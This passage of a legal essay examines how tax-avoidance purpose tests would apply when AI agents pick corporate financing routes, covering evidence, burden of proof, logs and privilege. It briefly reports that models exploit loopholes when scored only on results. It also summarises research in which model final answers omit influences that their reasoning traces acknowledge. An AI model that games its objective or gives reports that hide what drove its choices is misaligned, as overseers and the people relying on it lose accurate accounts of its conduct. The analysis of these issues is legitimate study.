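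The group has a better case if the agent's target is speed. Staff who ask for fast funding do not inevitably intend to save tax, just as the consultant does not inevitably intend a holiday. HMRC would have its best reply in the filing example, where the agent avoids a two-week delay by finding an untaxed route. The exemption is then the means of getting the money quickly, as avoiding betting duty was the means of saving the business in *Fisher*. The Court of Appeal in *Fisher* refused to separate the two aims, partly because hardly anyone avoids tax for its own sake.

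The comparison fails if the staff did not know how the agent saved the time. The family in *Fisher* knew that Gibraltar's duty was lower and made the transfer for that reason. The First-tier Tribunal found "no other reason for the transfer". Treating two aims as inseparable assumes that the taxpayer had both. The staff here had only one, and the agent's search for an untaxed route is not a second aim of theirs.

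The doctrine of unconscious purpose therefore applies best to people who know the facts that make a result unavoidable but have not thought about them. No court has applied it to people who did not know those facts. Doing so would make it very hard to distinguish a purpose from an effect, the distinction Falk protected in BlackRock.

### Removing tax from the score

A tribunal that wants to know why an agent chose a route could check whether the ranking changes when tax is ignored. In the loan example, the direct loan costs €750,000 a year in withholding tax, while the treaty route costs €120,000 a year to run. Assume that the treaty route can pay out in 3 days and the direct loan in 10. The route with the lower figure ranks first, whether the agent compares cost or payout time.

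| Instruction | Treaty route | Direct loan | Treaty route without tax | Direct loan without tax | Choice without tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Cut the withholding tax | €0 | €750,000 | Nothing to score | Nothing to score | None |
| (b) Minimise after-tax cost | €120,000 | €750,000 | €120,000 | €0 | Direct loan |
| (c) Fund as fast as possible | 3 days | 10 days | 3 days | 10 days | Treaty route |

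In version (a) the comparison is unnecessary because the staff stated the aim. In version (b) the ranking reverses when tax is removed, because the subsidiary then only adds a cost of €120,000 a year, and an agent minimising cost would have no reason to use it. That is strong evidence that the agent chose the treaty route for its tax result, although nobody mentioned treaties or withholding tax. In version (c) the ranking stays the same, which supports the group's account that speed determined the choice.

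However, version (c) can hide a tax reason. In the filing example, suppose the direct loan takes 16 days, 14 of them for the filing required for taxed payments, and the treaty route takes 3. Removing tax from the score changes nothing, because tax was never in the score. But without withholding tax there would be no filing, and the direct loan would be faster, at 2 days. A tribunal would have to remove the tax rules, and any delays they cause, from the whole problem to discover that the choice depended on them.

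The comparison also has to start when the agent was still free to choose, since a group that has already signed the documents might go ahead even if it lost the tax benefit. A BlackRock director gave evidence of this sort, but the Court of Appeal regarded it as entirely hypothetical because everyone still expected the saving when the board met. An agent's deployer should do no better by showing that the loan would have gone ahead despite a change in the law on the morning of completion.

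The comparison is evidence of why the agent chose a route, but it is not a legal test, because tax can change the ranking in innocent cases such as the factory loan or a near tie. Suppose two established lenders in a group would charge €100,000 and €101,000 before tax for a €100 million loan, and a €5,000 tax cost applies only to the first. The agent chooses the second lender because of tax, but few tribunals would call saving €5,000 of tax a main purpose of the loan. Lord Upjohn had this kind of choice in mind.

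The agent's ranking can also stay the same without the tax saving even when there was a tax purpose. A finance director might want the treaty route both because it is fast and because it saves €630,000 a year. The agent, scored only on speed, would have chosen that route without the saving. The director still has a tax reason, so a rule that covers "one of the main purposes" could still apply.

Burlington shows why dependence on a tax benefit need not be enough to trigger a purpose test. The company would have lost money on its purchase without the treaty exemption, but it won because it had used the treaty as the two states intended.

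Falk illustrated the point with an example that Mr Justice Cross had used in *Kleinwort Benson*, the 1960s case about a bank that bought debentures. Suppose a trader buys goods for £20 and sells them for £30, and the tax rate is 40%. If he can deduct the cost of the goods, he pays £4 tax on his £10 profit and keeps £6. If he can't, he pays £12 on the full sale price and loses £2. HMRC's barrister had argued that such a trader, unlike the bank, would make a profit with or without the deduction. Falk pointed out that this was wrong at the tax rates of the time. The trader's business depends on a tax deduction, yet it would be absurd to say that he trades in order to obtain one.

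The trader and the factory owner have a commercial activity that the tax system takes into account, but the new subsidiary in version (b) only passes interest back to its parent. Weil lists related parties, newly formed companies and structures driven only or mainly by treaty relief among the features that make a challenge more likely after Burlington. The flipped ranking helps to show that treaty relief drove the structure. A tribunal must then decide whether the tax purpose was a main one and apply the rule's other requirements, such as the treaty's object and purpose.

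### Leaving tax out to keep the record clean

A treasurer who knows all this may decide not to mention tax. He expects an agent to find the treaty route if he asks for the lowest cost, so he deletes the words "after tax" from the instruction. Under a subjective test this should not help him, because the test depends on his own aim, and he still wants the tax saving even though he hasn't asked for it explicitly.

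The change may not affect the agent's calculation. If the new instruction is to minimise the total cash that leaves the group, the direct loan still scores €750,000 and the treaty route €120,000, because the total includes withholding tax.

He could go further and replace cost with a proxy, a criterion that tends to produce the same result. He might, for example, tell the agent to use only lenders in five named countries, all of which have treaties with the borrower's state, or to avoid any route that needs a tax filing. Tax would then be absent from the score, so removing it would not change the ranking. But if he chose those countries or that condition to get the exemption, that choice brought his tax purpose into the arrangement. A tribunal would have to ask why he picked the proxy as well as why the agent picked the route.

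Such a treasurer faces the same risk as the directors in JTI, who already knew what the plan was for and were not helped by the removal of the savings calculation from the board papers. A tribunal may also infer that knowledge from how obvious the saving is. Tax Journal's *A Kwik decision from the Court of Appeal* reports that Falk found it "obvious" that the decision makers in Kwik-Fit understood the real benefit of the reorganisation, which was the group's net deduction. Corporate treasurers who set up a lending subsidiary in a treaty state will find it hard to deny that they understood the tax saving.

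Silence about tax does not prove bad faith. In BlackRock, the Upper Tribunal thought advisers could easily get round the legislation if telling people to ignore tax made a difference. The Court of Appeal considered this too sweeping, because directors can have a proper reason to leave tax out, as BlackRock's did.

An instruction can also leave tax out for a proper reason. A treasury team facing a deadline may score its agent on speed and leave tax to a specialist who reviews the plan later. A company may also exclude tax to see which structure makes commercial sense before anyone considers the tax result. In these cases, a tribunal should not treat the omission as evidence against the company. It should be more suspicious of a group that normally compares costs after tax and stops doing so only when it gives the work to an agent.

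A harder case is the treasurer who has no specific plan but suspects that the agent will find a way to save tax, and would rather not know. That suspicion is reasonable, because in experiments by Liu and colleagues a model exploited loopholes when asked only for a high score. If he hopes for a tax saving and avoids asking questions so that he can deny knowing about it, he has a tax aim even if he doesn't know the details. If he doesn't care whether tax is saved, he has been careless but has no tax purpose.

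The tentative remark in JTI about a company that goes along with a tax scheme "whatever its purposes might be" could cover the first treasurer's subsidiary, because a human promoter had a tax aim, but it does not clearly cover the second's. Under an objective test, the difference between the treasurers hardly matters, since the structure is the same and neither can easily give a commercial reason for it.

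### Designs that the agent rejected unseen

A human adviser might show a board three structures, whereas an agent might generate 400, score them all and show the staff only the highest-scoring one. The staff never see a more heavily taxed alternative, so they can truthfully say that they did not choose the treaty route over a direct loan.

Whether this helps them depends on the score they set. If it included tax, they told the agent in advance to reject a taxed route whenever the tax outweighed its other advantages. They can have wanted that without seeing the rejected plans. An employer who tells a recruiter to discard every application from candidates who want more than £50,000 has a purpose of limiting pay, even if he reads only the one application that remains. Delegating the sorting does not remove the aim behind it, though whether that aim was a main one is a separate question.

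Even if the score did not include tax, the size of the search can still be informative. Suppose 5 of the 400 plans use an untaxed route. If nothing in the score was connected with tax, and every plan was equally likely to win, one of those five would win on average only once in 80 searches. A tax-saving winner would be much less surprising if the score counted tax indirectly, or if the agent had started to look for untaxed routes on its own.

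But real plans do not have equal chances of winning, and an untaxed route may win for reasons unrelated to tax. The subsidiary in version (c) wins because it already has a bank account and loan documents. A tribunal would need to know why the five plans scored well before it could infer much from one of them winning.

The number of rejected plans is also a poor measure of how important tax was. If 380 of the 400 fail because they are too slow or need a bank's consent, and the agent ranks the remaining 20 by after-tax cost, tax decides the final choice, but only among routes the business could have used anyway. *Brebner* is then a reasonable comparison. If instead the first 20 plans are all workable direct loans, and the agent goes on to produce 380 variations with extra companies until one eliminates the tax, the total is the same, but the agent had already found what the business needed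 and spent the rest of its effort on the tax bill.

Under a subjective test, even the second search shows only how the software worked, unless a person asked for it, expected it or adopted its result for the tax saving. An observer applying an objective test can give that search more weight, because the extra companies appeared only after the agent had found a workable loan without them. The deployer would then have to explain what those companies were for.

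## Proving purpose from instructions, logs and model explanations

A corporate group that claims its AI agent chose a subsidiary for speed may have to prove it years later, when the staff have left and the software supplier has replaced the model. If nobody can reconstruct why the agent made that choice, the outcome may depend on who has the burden of proof.

### Who has to prove what

Kluwer International Tax Blog (2018) reports that most writers on the principal purpose test (PPT) put the initial burden of proof on the tax authority, which need only show that a tax purpose is a reasonable conclusion from the facts. The UN Tax Committee describes the exception for benefits that accord with the treaty's object and purpose as a possibility open to the person who would otherwise lose the benefit, so that person has to establish that the exception applies.

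This division is not firmly settled. *The Principal Purpose Test's Burden of Proof* discusses whether the OECD Commentary should specify who bears the burden, because scholars fear that countries will apply the test differently and unfairly favour one side. In the SC Lowy case, the Delhi tribunal already required more of the Indian authority than the treaty text does.

A taxpayer who claims a relief in a UK appeal normally has the burden of proof. In *MJP Media Services Ltd v HMRC*, the tribunal held that a company claiming a relief must prove its case on the balance of probabilities, meaning it is more likely than not to be true. The company had to show that certain payments were in cash, and the tribunal remarked that the company could easily have done so by producing the record. On this approach, a company that wants to deduct interest must show that saving tax was not a main purpose of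 its loan. Under the UK's general anti-abuse rule (GAAR), however, HMRC must prove the purpose.

The burden of proof can also affect penalties. Singh (2026), in *Court of Appeal considers burden of proof in penalty appeals*, describes a case about alleged alcohol fraud in which the court held that taxpayers who contest a penalty by denying that they owe the underlying tax must prove that they don't owe it. A company with no record of its agent's choice could therefore lose both the deduction and its best defence against a penalty.

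South Africa's section 80G presumes a tax purpose until the party that obtained the tax benefit rebuts it. According to Daily Maverick, the majority in Absa treated the section as a rule about evidence that does not limit whom the revenue service can tax. A company could therefore face tax as a party to an arrangement while another party, which might hold all the records, had to disprove the tax purpose.

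### When nobody can explain the agent's choice

Suppose the treasury agent's log is gone, and the group has only the contracts, the bank statements and the memories of its staff.

| Rule | Likely effect of the missing log |
|---|---|
| UK rule on company borrowing | The company loses unless its decision makers can convincingly explain what they wanted |
| UK GAAR | HMRC must make its case from the structure and other evidence |
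| PPT, purpose limb | The authority succeeds if the treaty benefit is the only reasonable explanation, and may fail if there is another |
| South African GAAR | The party that obtained the benefit loses unless other objective evidence shows a commercial function |

The UK borrowing rule concerns the company's purpose, not the agent's selection process, so directors who can explain why they wanted the loan, and whose emails support them, may succeed without the agent's log. But if they approved the loan only because the agent recommended it, they have little to tell the tribunal, and the log may be the company's only evidence of a commercial reason.

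A log that nobody can interpret is little better than a missing one. An agent may leave thousands of pages of abbreviated calculations that refer to files the group has since deleted. The party with the burden of proof then needs an expert who can connect those entries to the final plan.

### The records an agent leaves

Instructions are evidence of the purpose of whoever wrote them. They are fairly reliable because the writer did not yet know which plan the agent would produce. But a tribunal needs to see all the instructions, because one alone can mislead. For example, a treasurer may type "fund the borrower by Friday" into an agent that also follows a standing instruction from the group's tax department to avoid withholding tax.

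The optimisation target is evidence of what the person who set or approved it wanted. It can be more precise than an instruction because it gives each cost a weight. If a euro of tax counts the same as a euro of bank fees, the target is consistent with an ordinary wish to keep costs down. But if it counts as two euros, someone wanted to reduce tax for its own sake, or at least has to explain the difference. Earlier versions of the target also matter, since a change made the day before a large loan may need explaining.

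Alternatives that the agent scored and rejected are evidence of a person's purpose only if that person saw them or set the rule that eliminated them. A tribunal should also check when the agent produced the scores, because a comparison that a language model writes after choosing a plan may only serve to justify that plan.

Tool calls are the agent's requests to other programs, for instance to look up a treaty rate, get a quote from a bank or register a company. Ordinary software usually records them automatically, so they are better evidence of what the agent did than its own description. The purpose of a call can still be unclear. Any borrower paying interest abroad has to know the withholding rate, so one lookup proves little, but lookups for forty countries suggest a search for an untaxed route. The log does not show that any human wanted that search, but someone did give the agent access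 to the treaty database.

The summary given to the board is good evidence of what the directors read but much poorer evidence of why the agent chose the plan. It may also omit things the directors knew, as in JTI, where a tax calculation was removed from the board papers. According to the Court of Appeal, the law firm Eversheds had also drafted the minutes of that company's board meeting in advance. An agent can produce equally tidy minutes in seconds, so a tribunal has no reason to give an agent's minutes more weight.

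Tribunals are already wary of documents prepared with a tax dispute in mind. According to Slaughter and May, the First-tier Tribunal in Syngenta was sceptical of papers it thought tax advisers had reviewed to reduce the risk of a challenge. The company said it wanted to simplify the group's structure. According to JD Supra's *Reap What You Sow*, the tribunal found this reason was a "cover" and noted that key documents did not mention another claimed benefit, dividend planning. If someone asks an agent to rewrite a board paper so that HMRC is less likely to object, that request may be more informative about purpose than the finished paper.

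### A chief executive's conversations with ChatGPT

A person's conversations with an AI system can be the best evidence of their purpose. In *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*, a contract case decided in March 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery used such conversations to work out what a company had been trying to do. Krafton had bought a video game studio and promised the sellers a further payment if revenue was high enough. In 2025 its finance team projected a payment of $191.8 million, and its chief executive, Mr Kim, asked ChatGPT for help.

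The chatbot answered that the payment would be difficult to cancel. It later suggested an internal task force and drew up a strategy to use if no deal was possible, which included locking down the studio's access to the platform where it sold its games. Krafton followed most of the strategy and dismissed the studio's three leaders, saying that they intended to release a game too early. During the litigation, it instead said that the leaders had changed their roles and downloaded company data. The court held that the dismissals were a pretext for avoiding the payment, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Reinstates CEO After AI-Aided Earnout Takeover* (2026).

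The court did not need to decide whether ChatGPT had a purpose, because the conversations were evidence of Kim's purpose. A treasurer who asks an agent to justify a Cayman company without mentioning tax would leave similar evidence. Deleting the conversations may not help. Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, but the court had a message he sent to a colleague at the time about one of the answers.

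### Can a reasoning trace show why the agent chose a plan?

Many current models write a reasoning trace, text produced while working towards an answer. A trace might read "the subsidiary already has a bank account, so it is the fastest option". A tribunal would want to know whether the bank account led to the choice or the model would have picked the subsidiary anyway.

Researchers test whether a model's reasoning trace reflects what influenced its answer by planting a hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a model first answered a multiple-choice question. The researchers then repeated the question with an added sentence stating that a Stanford professor favoured a different answer, which they had picked at random. If the model switched to that answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and the researchers could check whether the trace reflected this.

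*Lie to Me* (2026) compared what models wrote in their traces with what they wrote in their final answers. Three models showed an extreme gap:

| Model | Traces that acknowledged the hint | Final answers that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

The final answer corresponds roughly to the summary a board receives. If an agent behaved like these models, its trace could contain a long discussion of the treaty exemption while the directors read only about bank accounts. A tribunal that wants to know whether the agent considered tax should therefore ask for the trace as well as the summary.

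Traces are also incomplete, although it is hard to measure by how much. *Lie to Me* used two automated methods to judge whether traces were faithful, meaning that the model acknowledged the hint's influence. One method gave an overall rate of 69.7% and the other 82.6%. Models acknowledged hints based on social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* disputes this way of measuring. It argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that searching for particular words can mislead because a model may repeat a hint that had no effect on its reasoning. Its experiments used small models, with roughly three to eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The objection matters less for a purpose test than for computer science, because a trace that omits an influence is a poor basis for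 finding that the influence was absent, even if the trace is faithful in some sense.

A commercial reason in a model's explanation is therefore weak evidence that this reason decided the choice, and the absence of any mention of tax is weak evidence that tax played no part. A trace that does discuss a tax saving is somewhat better evidence, because it shows that the model processed the saving, though not that the saving was decisive. Companies can still monitor traces for signs of tax avoidance. These experiments used short quiz questions, and an agent that spends hours arranging a loan may behave differently.

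Human witnesses also give incomplete accounts of their reasons, but cross-examination can test those accounts. In Syngenta, a director and the senior group tax manager were both cross-examined before the First-tier Tribunal. HMRC could also question a model, but a model asked months later why it chose a route would write a new explanation from whatever records it received, without remembering the decision.

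### Running the agent again

The hint experiments suggest a better method than relying on the model's explanation. The researchers changed the input and checked whether the answer changed. An expert witness could test a tax rule's influence the same way. In the loan example, comparing the rankings takes only arithmetic, because each route has a known score. When a language model chooses without a fixed formula, someone has to run it again with the changed input.

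The expert would restore the same version of the model and give it the original instructions, documents and tools. One set of runs would keep the 15% withholding tax on the direct loan, and the other would set the tax to zero and remove the related filing. Everything else would stay the same.

Comparing one run with the tax to one without it proves little, because language models often give different answers to the same request. If the agent picks the treaty route half the time whatever the tax rate, a quarter of such pairs would still show the treaty route with the tax and the direct loan without it, by chance. If the agent chose the treaty route in 90 of 100 runs with the tax and in 20 of 100 without it, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

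Even running the agent many times has limits. The supplier may have withdrawn the model or changed it without changing its name. The agent may have relied on bank quotes, web pages or earlier conversations that nobody saved, and an expert who fills these gaps with guesses is testing a different decision. Changing only the tax input is also difficult. Deleting the rate from the agent's documents does not remove what the model learned about tax treaties in training. If the expert tells the model that the tax is zero, it may treat the statement as a mistake or a sign of a test.

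Before re-running the agent, the two sides would have to agree on the model version, the inputs and the number of runs, or each could keep trying until it got a helpful result. Even a successful re-run shows only what made the agent choose the route. Under a subjective test, the tribunal must still connect that result to a person's aim, while under an objective test the result can carry more weight by itself.

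### Whether a tax authority can read the conversations

American courts began to rule in 2026 on whether litigants can keep their conversations with AI systems confidential. One case was *United States v. Heppner* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with fraud, had used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. Investigators found about 31 documents recording these exchanges. Heppner claimed attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice.

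Judge Rakoff rejected the privilege claim. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to third parties, including regulators, so Heppner could not expect confidentiality. The judge found it a closer question whether Heppner had used Claude to obtain legal advice, but Heppner had done so on his own initiative. If his lawyers had directed him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent. Sending the documents to the lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.

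Heppner also relied on the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff rejected this argument too, because the lawyers had neither prepared the documents nor asked for them, and the documents did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time.

Other courts have been more protective of work product. Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes on Whether AI-Generated Materials Warrant Work Product* describes *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which a federal judge in Michigan protected a self-represented litigant's AI materials, reasoning that AI programs are "tools, not persons". Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports a similar decision in *Tate Group v. Legacy*, in which a Texas judge privately reviewed the withheld ChatGPT conversations and held that a non-lawyer does not necessarily lose work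 product protection by sharing information with the chatbot.

These decisions probably do little to help a company whose agent planned a loan. Work product protection requires that someone already expects litigation, and a treasury team usually arranges financing years before any dispute. Attorney-client privilege fits better if tax lawyers direct the agent's work. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists that situation among the questions *Heppner* left open, along with the use of a non-public AI tool and the effect of a different privacy policy. A company that runs an agent on its own servers under its lawyers' instructions would have a much stronger claim than Heppner had. Courts outside the United States apply their own privilege rules and need not follow these rulings.

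A taxpayer with the burden of proof can weaken its own case by successfully claiming privilege. If the company argues that its agent selected the subsidiary for speed, the log it withholds may be the only evidence that could prove that claim.
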